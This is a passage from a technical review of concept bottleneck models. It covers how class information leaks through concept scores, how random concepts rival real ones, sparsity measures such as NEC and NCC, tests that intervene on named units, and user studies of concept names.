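The made-up five-unit bottleneck is a small example of leakage, which is information in the scores that the names don't cover. Without the "lisbon" unit, the "street" unit has an activation of 2 on ordinary streets and 1.92 on steep ones. A classifier can compute 100 × street − 196, which is +4 for an ordinary street and −4 for a steep one. This separates the two perfectly, but the only word in the classifier's explanation is "street".

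The name "street" in that example is correct, since the unit responds only to streets, but the size of its response leaks information about steepness. Conversely, a unit that responds only to suspension bridges but is named "lisbon" has the wrong name and may leak nothing. Renaming fixes the "lisbon" unit, but it would fix the "street" unit only if the new name described how steepness changes the second decimal of the response.

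Concept errors and leakage can occur separately. On the synthetic shapes, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a layer that got every concept right, but the classifier they trained on top of it still scored 0.56 on a leakage measure that should be zero. A classifier that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes can't exploit leakage, even when the layer beneath it gets many concepts wrong.

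A sparse classifier would probably not learn the large weight in the "street" example, since training would penalize it heavily. That weight isn't necessary, though, because with thousands of units the classifier can collect small amounts of unnamed information from many of them, using modest weights.

### Recovering the activations from meaningless concepts

Many CBMs score a concept as a weighted sum of the backbone's activations. Suppose a backbone outputs two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the class score of an ordinary classifier is a₁ − a₂. Now give a bottleneck two concepts with random weights and silly names:

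pizza = a₁ + 2a₂
turnip = 3a₁ + a₂

Because 0.6 × turnip − 0.8 × pizza = a₁ − a₂, a classifier on "pizza" and "turnip" can match the ordinary one on every image. If the activations are 2 and 1, the scores are 4 for pizza and 7 for turnip. The explanation would read "turnip +4.2, pizza −3.2", and the total of 1 would be correct.

This works in general, as Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved. Take a backbone with d activations and a linear classifier with weights v, and try to imitate that classifier using k random concepts. The average squared error is at most

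S × (1 − k/d) × ‖v‖² when k is smaller than d, and 0 otherwise

where S is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. With CLIP's 1,024 numbers, 512 random concepts halve this limit and 1,024 bring the error to zero.

Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that fewer concepts can be enough, and gave the recipe for recovering the activations exactly. They made three assumptions.

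1. The activations fill only an m-dimensional flat subspace, so that a = Uy. Here y is a list of m numbers and the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1.
2. The original classifier is linear, with class scores Wa.
3. The concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a random matrix with K rows, K is at least m, and σ is a function that can be undone, such as tanh.

Undoing σ gives σ⁻¹(c) = PUy. Write M for PU, a table with K rows and m columns. Because P is random, the columns of M are independent with probability 1, so M has a pseudoinverse M⁺ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ, for which M⁺M is the identity. The rest follows:

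y = M⁺σ⁻¹(c)
a = UM⁺σ⁻¹(c)
class scores = WUM⁺σ⁻¹(c)

The K meaningless scores therefore determine both the activations and the original prediction. Many CBMs have no σ, and in those WUM⁺ is a single weight matrix that an ordinary linear classifier can learn.

The assumptions don't hold exactly in practice. Real activations lie near curved surfaces, not flat ones, so a classifier might have to be non-linear to recover them. Sparsity penalties also discourage the dense weights that the recipe needs. The ReLU in an SAE can't be inverted either, but this doesn't protect Discover-then-Name from leakage, because an SAE is trained to make the activations recoverable.

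Schmalwasser and colleagues also ran the experiment on bird species, CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and the synthetic shapes. As they added random concepts, accuracy rose towards that of a model without a bottleneck, and the original activations became easier to rebuild from the scores. CBMs with real concepts did only slightly better than CBMs of the same size with random concepts.

### Random words as concepts

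Researchers had noticed something like this before there was a theory for it. In 2023 Karsten Roth and colleagues found that random words and characters worked about as well as real descriptions in CLIP's zero-shot classification. This isn't quite leakage, because they didn't train a classifier on the scores. An Yan and colleagues trained one the same year and found that a random set of concepts approached the accuracy of a carefully chosen set as the number of concepts grew.

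Tapli and colleagues later ran a version of this test when they put random letter strings into a linear CBM. They trace the result to the model's two linear steps. The first multiplies the activations by a table of concept weights and the second multiplies the output by a table of class weights, which is the same as multiplying by a single combined table. With enough concepts, the whole model is equivalent to the plain linear classifier.

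Their remedy is to compute the concept scores with a small network that has a ReLU in the middle, so that the two steps no longer merge and the choice of words matters. Replacing the concepts with random words lowered the non-linear model's accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, but hardly changed the linear model's. But the non-linear model reached 85.5% with sensible concepts, so it must still have got roughly 60% with random ones, on a task with a hundred classes. Tapli and colleagues themselves want further checks for leakage.

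In a test on 200 bird species, De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept in VLG-CBM with the word "bird" followed by a random dictionary word, as in "bird pizza". The model practically matched the ordinary network without a bottleneck, while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

In VLG-CBM, class information leaks in through the labels on the training images. To save computation, VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes and runs the object detector for that concept only on images of those classes. Suppose "bird pizza" is assigned only to the great grey shrike. The detector marks "bird pizza" on some shrike photographs but is not run for that concept on other birds. A unit that learns these labels becomes a shrike detector, and the classifier then needs only one weight to predict "great grey shrike".

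De Santis and colleagues then had the detector check every concept on every image. Accuracy dropped substantially for both random words and real concepts. They used this version of VLG-CBM in their other comparisons.

### Counting the concepts behind a decision

If a classifier can hide information across many units, an obvious response is to limit how many it may use. Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

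NEC = (1/C) × Σ_r (number of units with a non-zero weight to class r)

where C is the number of classes. In the crosswalk example "crosswalk" has four non-zero weights and "downtown" has two, so the NEC is 3. To reach a target, Srivastava and colleagues start with a λ so high that almost every weight is zero and lower it step by step. They then delete the smallest leftover weights until the count is exact.

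They used the same idea to check whether a list of the top five concepts explains a decision. They took three earlier CBMs for classifying birds, kept only the five largest weights for each class, and ran the models again. The prediction changed on 49% of images for Label-free CBM, 81% for LaBo, and 98% for LM4CV, a method with a short concept list and a dense classifier. For VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5, it changed on 0.12%.

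NEC is a harsh limit when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, even if one class covers very different-looking images. De Santis and colleagues therefore count concepts for each decision, not for the whole model. Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) uses u, the absolute size of a unit's contribution. For each image and class, they sort the contributions from largest to smallest and find

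n = the smallest number for which u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₙ₎ ≥ τ × (sum of all the u's)

NCC is the average of n over all images and classes. The threshold τ is usually 0.95, so an NCC of 5 means that, on average, five concepts account for 95% of a class's contributions.

For "crosswalk", 95% of 3.19 is 3.03. The three largest contributions sum to only 2.71, so n is 4. For "downtown", 95% of 2.58 is 2.45, and n is 2. The NCC for this photograph is 3, the same as the NEC. On the overcast version, "sunlight" contributes nothing, n for "crosswalk" falls to 3, and the NCC falls to 2.5. The NEC is still 3 because the weights haven't changed.

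The difference grows when there are many small contributions. With the sixty extra units of +0.10 imagined earlier, reaching 95% of the "crosswalk" total would take 60 of the 64 units.

Using absolute sizes also prevents large contributions of opposite sign from cancelling. For example, the two "curve" units at +0.9 and −0.8 count as 1.7 rather than 0.1. De Santis and colleagues end their printed explanations with a "sum of all other concepts", a net figure that could hide such a pair.

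When τ is 1, NCC equals NEC as long as no score is exactly zero. That holds for the rescaled scores of Mechanistic CBM but not for raw SAE activations, most of which are zero on any one image. Using NCC instead of NEC made the most difference on skin lesions, which have only seven classes. At NCC = 5, Mechanistic CBM used 47 different concepts and reached 72.8% accuracy, compared with 29 concepts and 69.4% at NEC = 5.

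### Discover-then-Name with five concepts

De Santis and colleagues compared several CBMs at an NCC of 5. For skin lesions, the table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each of the seven classes, because some kinds of lesion are much more common than others.

| Model | Backbone | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | ResNet trained for the task | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
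| Mechanistic CBM | same as the black box | 73.7% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every image checked | same as the black box | 69.1% | 64.6% | not run |
| Label-free CBM | same as the black box | 58.1% | 64.3% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name | CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.2% | 39.9% | 46.7% |
| Discover-then-Name | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 42.5% | 60.2% |

Discover-then-Name's ImageNet accuracy falls from 72.9% to 46.7% with the smaller backbone, and from 79.5% to 60.2% with the larger one, when it is limited to five concepts per class. Its best results apparently depend on many more concepts.

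The gap to Mechanistic CBM comes partly from the difference in backbones. Mechanistic CBM's black box learned its features from ImageNet labels, so its last layer already arranges images by class, and a few well-chosen directions can separate them. CLIP was not trained on those classes. A fairer comparison is between each model and a linear classifier on its own backbone. The two versions of Discover-then-Name lose about 27 and 20 points against that classifier, and Mechanistic CBM loses 4. This comparison still favours the backbone trained on ImageNet. The cleanest comparison in the table is between Mechanistic CBM and Label-free CBM, which use the same ResNet-50. Label-free CBM trails by 10 points on ImageNet.

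General-purpose concepts are also coarse. They work for a photograph of a groom. Discover-then-Name has a "bridal" unit that contributes +6.42 to "bridegroom", while "couple" contributes +2.05 and "bejing" (sic) +1.12. Mechanistic CBM's largest contribution for the same image is "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet", at +4.07. Both models classify the groom mostly by the wedding around him, and a short list of concepts makes this easy to see. But five general concepts aren't enough to tell two shrike species apart, because that takes finer distinctions.

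When De Santis and colleagues varied the concept count from 5 to 30 and averaged the results, Discover-then-Name's ImageNet accuracy recovered to 57.2% and 70.0%. The larger version slightly beat Label-free CBM (69.1%), but Mechanistic CBM still led with 73.6%. The task-agnostic method can give short explanations or accuracy close to the backbone's, but apparently not both.

### Whether short lists stop the leak

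If sparsity stopped leakage, a bottleneck of random concepts would do little better than guessing when its classifier can use only a few of them. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by comparing untrained concept layers with trained ones at an NEC of 5.

| Images and backbone | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
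| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit makes a difference, because random concepts lose far more accuracy than real ones do. But random concepts still reach 18.0% on ImageNet, 180 times the accuracy of guessing, and on birds with the ResNet-18 they beat Label-free CBM by 15 points. VLG-CBM leads in every row, but these figures come from its original version, with class-by-class labelling, so some of that lead may have the same source as the success of "bird pizza".

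A limit of five weights per class is looser than it sounds. The random layer for ImageNet had 4,096 units, and training could pick the five that happened to line up best with each class. The prediction also depends on the scores of all 1,000 classes, so up to 5,000 weights affect each decision, although the reader sees only five.

Random directions also work much better on a backbone that has already learned to separate the classes, which is why they give 25.4% on the same birds with CLIP and 68.9% with the ResNet. Mechanistic CBM uses such a backbone. De Santis and colleagues ran it with random words on birds, and its real concepts gave higher accuracy when three to five concepts contributed. From about ten upwards, real and random concepts gave similar accuracy. A classifier whose explanation lists ten sensible concepts may therefore be just as accurate with random words in their place.

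Accuracy at a low NCC is still somewhat informative on a hard task. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5 for naming and labelling, Mechanistic CBM's accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet, but only from 73.7% to 71.4% on birds. They suggest that the smaller tasks may be more prone to leakage, because separating 200 species or seven kinds of lesion takes less information than separating 1,000 classes. They conclude that NCC controls the trade-off between accuracy and leakage but does not eliminate leakage.

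### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute leakage to the original design, which trains each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly.

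They demonstrated this on Shapes3D, the computer renderings of simple objects. The task was to name an object's shape, and the only concepts were its colour and size. These reveal almost nothing about shape, so a true bottleneck should leave the classifier close to guessing. The ordinary CBM got 100% of shapes right. It also predicted its concepts perfectly, so the problem didn't show up in either its task accuracy or its concept accuracy.

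To measure the leak, they trained networks to predict a property that was not among the concepts, such as the colour of the floor. One network received only the true concepts and the other received the units' scores as well. The measure is the share of the uncertainty about the property that the scores removed:

(uncertainty given the concepts − uncertainty given the concepts and the scores) / total uncertainty

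The scores removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and walls, compared with 45.5% for the internal layer of a network without concepts. They also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the orientation of the scene, which was irrelevant to the task. Leakage therefore doesn't need an incentive, because some information about the image passes through the network even when it doesn't help with the task.

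Their remedy, the Minimal CBM, adds a training penalty on the squared distance between a unit's score and a fixed target, which is +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Every picture with a street would get the same "street" score, so the difference between 2 and 1.92 would disappear. On Shapes3D, the strongest penalty eliminated the leakage and lowered accuracy to 30.1%, about what a classifier should reach from colour and size alone.

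The penalty was less effective on photographs. At its strongest, it reduced measured leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR10 and from 3.8% to 2.4% on birds, and task accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points on both. Almudévar and colleagues say that removing leakage completely remains difficult on such varied images. The penalty also requires the true value of every concept, which a discovered unit doesn't have. GPT-4.1's labels could be used instead, but the penalty would then tie the unit more tightly to GPT-4.1's mistakes.

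An older fix is to pass the classifier only a yes or no for each concept. Marton Havasi and colleagues did this in 2022, reasoning that a classifier can't read hidden information from a score's decimals if there are none. In tests by Almudévar and colleagues, a version of this model that also accounts for dependencies between concepts got 29.7% on Shapes3D, so it closed the leak there about as well as the penalty did. On birds it reached 75.5%, only 2 points below the ordinary CBM.

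Yes-or-no scores can still leak information through their pattern. Eight of them have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code. A single score would be enough for "bird pizza", since a unit that is on for shrikes and off for everything else reveals the class. Rounding an SAE's 8,192 activations to on or off would leave room for a great many such codes.

De Santis and colleagues suggest that adding more bottleneck layers might make it harder for information to leak through, but they haven't tried it. Almudévar and colleagues propose putting the leftover information in an extra, unnamed unit. Explanations would then list that unit alongside the named concepts, and its contribution would show how much of the decision the named concepts don't account for.

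## Intervening on a named concept to see whether the model uses it

Suppose a bottleneck for sorting birds into landbirds and waterbirds has a unit named "water" that actually responds to blue backgrounds. Of 1,000 photographs, 200 show blue water, 10 show brown water, and 15 show a blue wall or a clear sky with no water. The unit fires on the 215 with a blue background. It therefore fires on 200 of the 210 photographs that show water, and 200 of the 215 photographs it fires on show water. This gives the name "water" an F1 score of 0.94, so the name looks excellent.

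When the classifier labels a photograph of a gull on a lake "waterbird", the explanation lists "water +3.0", the product of the unit's activation of 2 and its weight of 1.5. The number is correct and the photograph shows water, but the water made no difference, since the unit would have contributed the same +3.0 for a gull in front of a blue wall and nothing for a gull on a muddy river. To find out whether the water itself matters, someone has to intervene and see whether the result changes.

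### Changing the unit or changing the picture

One option is to set the unit's activation to zero and recompute the prediction. A linear classifier's score is a sum, so we know in advance that the "waterbird" score will fall by exactly 3.0, the unit's contribution. We learn only whether the predicted class changes, which also depends on the "landbird" score. This test shows that the classifier relies on the unit, but the result would be the same whether the unit detected water, blue or canoes, because the calculation doesn't use the name.

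A researcher can instead edit the picture, for instance by replacing the lake with a field. If the score falls, the model as a whole, including the backbone, depends on something the edit changed. But the edit removes the blue, the reflections and the shoreline along with the water, and it may affect several units at once. To connect the effect to the "water" unit, the researcher must also record that unit's activation before and after the edit, as Schrodi and colleagues did when they removed a saw blade from a photograph.

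The effect of switching off a unit is less predictable when more of the network lies between the unit and the output. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets people weaken or strengthen SAE units in CLIP for a single image. In one of their examples, CLIP labels a woman in a lab coat "nurse", and the user can switch off a unit named "woman" to see whether the label changes to "doctor".

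Eight machine learning researchers and engineers used the tool on images that CLIP got wrong because of the person's gender or because of text written on the picture. All eight corrected both kinds of error by adjusting units. Some did so without identifying what had gone wrong or which unit was responsible, so a corrected prediction is weak evidence that the user understood the error.

### The Waterbirds test

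The best evidence that Discover-then-Name's names are useful for intervening comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of their photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. In the version that Rao and colleagues used, every landbird in the training set is on land and every waterbird is on water, so a classifier can do very well in training by looking only at the background. The test set breaks the link between bird and background, so it shows how much the classifier relied on the background.

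Rao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on their existing bottleneck and kept only the five largest weights for each class. The units for "landbird" were named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic". Those for "waterbird" were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". They used only the names to sort the ten units into five about birds and five not about birds, then tested the classifier with each group alone.

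| Units in use | All test photographs | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.8% | 98.6% | 93.3% | 71.3% | 57.5% |
| Only the five bird units | 89.4% | 96.8% | 91.4% | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| Only the other five | 60.8% | 95.0% | 85.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% |

Keeping only the bird units raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, mostly through better accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background. Keeping only the other units cut overall accuracy to 60.8%. That classifier still did well when the background matched the bird but was wrong about 70% of the time when it didn't, as expected if those units mostly detect scenery. The names were therefore accurate enough to use for reducing a known bias, even though Rao and colleagues had not built the bottleneck for a bird task.

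The test gives much less evidence about any single name, because it uses only one yes-or-no fact from each. If the "sparrow" unit responded to robins, or to small brown animals in general, a person would still have put it with the birds and every number in the table would be the same. "Clic" was put in the right group, although it is hard to say what it means. The test also covers only ten of the 8,192 units, the ones with the largest weights on a task where a rough distinction is enough.

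The table also suggests that the bird units don't respond only to birds. A classifier that ignored the background would be equally accurate on land and on water. With only the bird units in use, accuracy on waterbirds was still 20 points lower on land than on water, compared with 36 points before, and accuracy on landbirds was 10 points lower on water than on land, compared with 27. Units such as "gull" and "ducks" most likely respond partly to the water that usually surrounds those birds.

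### When removing concepts by name backfires

Other papers have repeated this kind of test, including *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), which also sorts the concepts by hand. The repair doesn't always work. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, had six people remove the concepts that looked irrelevant from two models trained on Waterbirds. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst.

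In PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches rather than words, removing concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4%. In Post-hoc CBM, which uses CLIP to score written phrases, removing concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9% on average, though results varied greatly between sessions. When a language model chose which concepts to remove, it fell to 2.5%.

Enouen and Galhotra suspect that Post-hoc CBM got worse because it used only about 10 to 30 concepts and relied on background concepts more than bird ones. That can't be the full explanation, since Rao and colleagues' classifier had ten units and improved. How much the remaining units encode about birds probably matters more than how many there are.

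Retraining the final layer without the removed concepts raised Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy to 33.2%, but the classifier then relied on other background concepts. With "beach", "harbor" and "lake" gone, "water" entered the top five concepts for waterbirds, and "bamboo" entered the top five for landbirds.

Enouen and Galhotra's own method uses the removed concepts' scores to reweight the training photographs, so that a waterbird on grass counts for more than one on a beach. It also blends pictures of the removed concepts into the photographs that fit the bias. Worst-group accuracy rose to 51.9%, again with a wide spread. The correction depended on the removed names, although they no longer appear in the model.

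Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, switched off background units inside CLIP itself, which classified birds by comparing each image with the text of the class names. They chose units that were more active on water backgrounds than on land, without using the units' names. At the best of 12 layers, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6%, and at seven layers it didn't change. Worst-group accuracy reached 36.6% when they accepted some loss of accuracy on the other groups. Rao and colleagues had an easier task because their classifier could use only ten units. CLIP's output depends on the whole network, so information about the background can affect the output in many other ways.

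### Turning a unit up

Steering tests a unit by raising its activation and checking what the model then outputs. Kulkarni and colleagues used such a test to prune their SAE. Their steerability score compares LLaVA's one-word answer with the name of the unit whose activation they raised. This table splits the units at the average steerability score and at the average interpretability score, which measures how well a unit's activations match its name.

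| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

About 81% of the 65,536 units were therefore below average in interpretability, steerability or both. Because that share depends on using averages as cut-offs, the relationship between the two scores is more informative. Of the units with high interpretability, 49% also had high steerability, compared with 41% of the units with low interpretability. How well a unit's name fits the images that activate it is evidently a poor predictor of whether the unit can produce the named thing in the model's output.

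Joseph and colleagues measured steerability without using names. They set one unit in CLIP to a fixed strength on every part of the image and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. The score is

S = average over images of Σ (probability of the word after steering − probability before)²

where the sum runs over the words. If steering moves all the probability onto n words equally, and those words started near zero, S is n × (1/n)² = 1/n. A unit that produces a single word scores 1, and one that spreads its effect over ten words scores 0.1, which was the threshold for calling a unit steerable.

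By this standard, 1,322 of the 12,000 sampled units (11%) were steerable, and about 100 of those moved all the probability to one word. The share was typically 10 to 15% across CLIP's deeper layers. Some of the units that weren't steerable may still be good. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some need to act together with others, and that the vocabulary may lack a word for what some units represent.

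A high score also doesn't mean that the unit has one meaning. Joseph and colleagues point out that a unit raising "carrot" and "organization" equally would count as highly specific. It would score 0.5, five times the threshold.

Steering would be almost useless for checking the names in Discover-then-Name. That method's SAE reconstructs CLIP's final output, so raising one unit's activation far enough makes its dictionary vector dominate the output, and the word closest to the output is then the word closest to that vector. Rao and colleagues named each unit by finding that same word, so steering would only return the name they had already chosen. The suspension-bridge unit that they renamed "lisbon" after deleting "bridge" from the vocabulary would produce "lisbon", and even a dead unit would pass the test.

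### Removing the units that matter most

Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether the classifier in their Gated Concept Adapters for text uses the units that seem to support its answer. For each correct label, they ranked units by the product of activation, classifier weight, and the importance the model assigned to the unit's layer. They then set the top ten units to zero and recomputed the prediction. As a control, they removed ten units at random.

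On a task with 28 emotions, removing the top units lowered the probability of the label by 0.283 on average, while removing random units lowered it by 0.001. For toxic comments, the drops were 0.347 and 0.003. When a language model had to fill in a missing verb through such units, removing the top ones changed its answer 36% of the time, compared with 3% when random ones were removed.

The gaps are large partly because the top units are, by definition, those that add most to the score, while most random units are close to zero. In the toxicity model, ten units accounted for 96% of the total activation. Choosing the random units from those active on the same comment would have made the test harder.

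Ranjbar and colleagues say that the gap shows reliance on the selected units but doesn't prove that any of them is a clean concept. For example, one of their controls, a single-layer model trained only for accuracy, without any of the penalties meant to make units interpretable, had the largest gap on the emotion task, at 0.479. The test also doesn't use the names, so the toxicity unit whose name wrongly included "Anti-Muslim sentiment" could easily pass it.

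They also swapped the identity group mentioned in a comment and measured the change in the toxicity score, taken before it is converted to a probability. The average change was 0.45. They then froze the model and trained only a multiplier for each unit and label, plus a small correction to each label's constant. This reduced the average change to 0.24, while the F1 score for toxicity fell from 0.708 to 0.698. The swap directly tests whether the model is sensitive to identity, without relying on the units' names. It is also a cleaner edit than most changes to a photograph, because the rest of the comment stays the same.

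### Hiding a concept in the image

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automated the edit for images. The method needs only a concept's name, a collection of images and the model's outputs, so it works on any image model, with or without a bottleneck.

1. Use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to find the 50 images that best match the name.
2. Divide each image into patches and select those that match the name unusually well, typically about 7% of them.
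3. Hide the selected patches in seven ways, including blurring them, filling them with black, white or noise, and shifting their hue to the opposite colour.
4. Keep the version in which the change to SigLIP's image vector points most nearly in the direction of the concept.
5. Subtract the model's probability for the class on the edited image from its probability on the original.

The result of step 5 is the concept's effect on one image. To compare concepts across a dataset, Tokas and colleagues average this effect over the images and divide by its standard deviation, which lowers the scores of concepts with inconsistent effects. The choice of fill matters because black rectangles are unusual in photographs, and a model may react to the rectangle itself.

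Tokas and colleagues compared the method's ranking of concepts with the effect of blacking out regions that people had marked on photographs of faces. The rank correlation was between 0.42 and 0.62, depending on the classifier. They also trained separate CBMs to imitate each classifier and used the CBMs' weights as explanations, which gave correlations of at most 0.29. This comparison favours their method, because its scores and the reference values both came from hiding regions.

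To answer that objection, they added coloured blocks to the training images, a different colour for each class, and varied how many images had one. A classifier that learned to rely more on the blocks should depend less on real concepts. Their scores followed this pattern on both datasets they tried, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. The imitation CBMs gave inconsistent results.

The method can't hide a concept that has no location in the image, such as lighting. SigLIP is also used to locate the concept, so if it confuses related concepts, that affects which patches are hidden. The score describes the model's output, not a particular unit, so checking a name in a bottleneck would also require recording the unit's activation on the same pairs of images.

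### Which tests would expose the "water" unit

The "water" unit might detect water of any colour, blue backgrounds of any kind, or only blue water. This table shows how each test would change the unit's contribution to "waterbird" if the unit were a perfect detector of one of these. The first three tests use the gull on the blue lake, and the last starts with a gull in front of a grey wall.

| Test | Water | Blue backgrounds | Blue water only |
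|---|---|---|---|
| Set the unit to zero | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Black out the lake | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Turn the lake yellow | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Paint the grey wall blue | 0 | +3.0 | 0 |

Switching the unit off can't show whether it detects water or the color blue, and neither can hiding the lake in the image. *Hide and Seek* includes a hue shift that would turn a blue lake yellow, but it picks the fill automatically and would probably choose one that also destroys the water's texture, so a researcher would have to select the hue shift manually. Even then, a real water detector might respond less to a yellow lake, because yellow lakes are rare in the backbone's training data. Painting a wall blue gives better evidence, since water can't cause a rise in the unit's activation there. An agent that edits images to name units, like the one in AnyBottle, could run both tests if it proposed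 blue as an alternative explanation.

The Waterbirds test also wouldn't reveal that the "water" unit detects blue. A person would treat "water" as background and remove it, and accuracy would probably improve, because neither a blue background nor a lake is a reliable guide to the species. The wrong name would matter if someone reused the bottleneck to find flooded streets in aerial photographs, because the unit would miss brown floodwater and respond to blue roofs.

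## What people conclude from concept names

A wrong name like the one on the "water" unit does harm only when somebody acts on it, so the harm depends on what readers infer. Most readers will ignore a name that is obviously out of place. In examples from Rao and colleagues, the explanation for a football field includes "districts" and the one for a brass memorial plaque includes "truth". They think both units responded by mistake. Partly right names are harder to ignore, because readers can supply the missing connection themselves.

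### Names that are nearly right

In one example, Discover-then-Name recognises a junkyard, and the largest contributions are corrosion +1.70, car +1.12, toaster +0.83, van +0.63 and abandoned +0.57. Rao and colleagues attribute "toaster" to the corroded surface in the picture. If they are right, a reader will underestimate how much the rust matters. Someone who imagines the same cars with fresh paint would subtract 1.70 for "corrosion", but the score could fall by up to 2.53, because the "toaster" contribution might disappear too.

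For a photograph of a glacier, the leading concepts include "alps" and "everest". Rao and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the model relies partly on what a scene looks like. But a reader could also conclude that the model identifies the place, and so expect a glacier in Patagonia to score lower. If the units respond to any snowy peak, the Patagonian glacier would score about the same.

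The bee eater example in which "gentoo" contributes +3.44 also comes from Discover-then-Name, not from one of the older models that Rao and colleagues compare it with. The other leading concepts are parrot +2.63, sparrow +1.10, crow +0.88 and arabidopsis (a small plant) +0.77. A reader might conclude that the model has partly mistaken the bird for a penguin, and therefore distrust a correct prediction. The same slides list "penguins" +0.70 among the reasons for "butternut squash", perhaps because of the squash's outline.

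Names that are partly right can go wrong in at least four ways, and each leads to a different false prediction about the model.

| Error | Example | What a reader would wrongly predict |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "tree" for a unit that responds to Christmas trees | An oak will raise the class score |
| Too narrow | "motorcycle racing" for a unit that also responds to a baseball player and a cyclist | A baseball player will leave the score unchanged |
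| Associated thing that is absent | "canoeing" for a lagoon without a canoe | The score depends on a canoe |
| Right only for the strongest images | "pupil" for a unit that also responds to sunflowers and a wheel | The picture contains an eye |

The "motorcycle racing" example comes from Schrodi and colleagues, who showed GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, the nine image crops that best matched a concept and asked for a description of one to three words. Most of the crops fitted its description, but they suspect that the concept is really safety equipment. In large datasets, the images that activate the "pupil" unit most strongly show eyes of many species. In datasets with few eyes, they include sunflowers, a flower pot from above and a wheel. Rao and colleagues count this in the unit's favour because all of these look somewhat like a pupil, but the name is still wrong for someone reading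 an explanation of the wheel image.

An explanation alone rarely shows which error a name contains. The name "gentoo" might be too narrow, because the unit responds to a marking that many birds share. Or it might be right only for the strongest images, because gentoos activate the unit most and bee eaters activate it much less. Telling these errors apart requires looking at the unit's images.

### Rating an explanation and predicting the model

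Most user studies of concept explanations ask people for their opinions of the explanations. Participants in the Discover-then-Name study, for example, rated how well names fitted the images that most strongly activated each unit. Gong and colleagues showed volunteers only images that the models had classified correctly, and asked them to rate statements including "There is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction". A volunteer who sees a photograph, a few phrases and the predicted class can judge whether long legs are a good reason to call a bird a heron, but not whether the model used that reason.

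Schrodi and colleagues asked ten people with a strong background in machine learning to compare explanations from Schrodi's model and from Label-free CBM. Each person saw 20 ImageNet pictures and said which model's explanation was easier to understand. They preferred Schrodi's model in 65 to 70% of the 200 comparisons and Label-free CBM in about 15%. Each explanation showed five concepts with names and image crops, but not how much each concept contributed. Schrodi and colleagues had also reviewed GPT-4o's names and edited or rewritten the poor ones, so the study did not test unchecked automatic names.

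Participants most often cited the concepts' relevance to the prediction, in 66.5% of comparisons. They cited relevance to the image in 55%. For eleven of their own examples, Schrodi and colleagues also counted how many of the top five concepts were visible in the image. Their model had 49 visible concepts out of 55, compared with 14 for Label-free CBM and 16 for VLG-CBM.

People seem to trust explanations more when the concept names fit the picture. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) combined a model's accuracy, how few concepts it uses per image, and the share of those concepts that are present in the image into one score. This score matched people's trust more closely than standard measures did. But a name can fit the picture without describing what the unit responds to. In a photo of a gull on a blue lake, the name "water" fits even if the unit responds to blue.

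Concept names that fit an image poorly can also be useful. When Label-free CBM misclassified a broom as a flute, its top concepts included "mellow, flute-like sound" and "bagpipe". This explanation isn't comprehensible, but it would rightly make a reader suspect the prediction.

Asking people to predict something is a stricter test than asking for their opinion. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people saw images representing a discovered concept and picked another image that belonged with them. They also identified the image that didn't belong in a set, and named concepts in one or two words or wrote "no pattern". These tasks test whether people can understand a concept from its images, but not whether a machine-generated name would help them.

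In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people on Mechanical Turk to look for concepts in an image and use an explanation to predict the model's answer. Three groups got explanations listing 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example images for a class instead. Panousis and Marcos cite this work for the finding that people prefer a handful of concepts.

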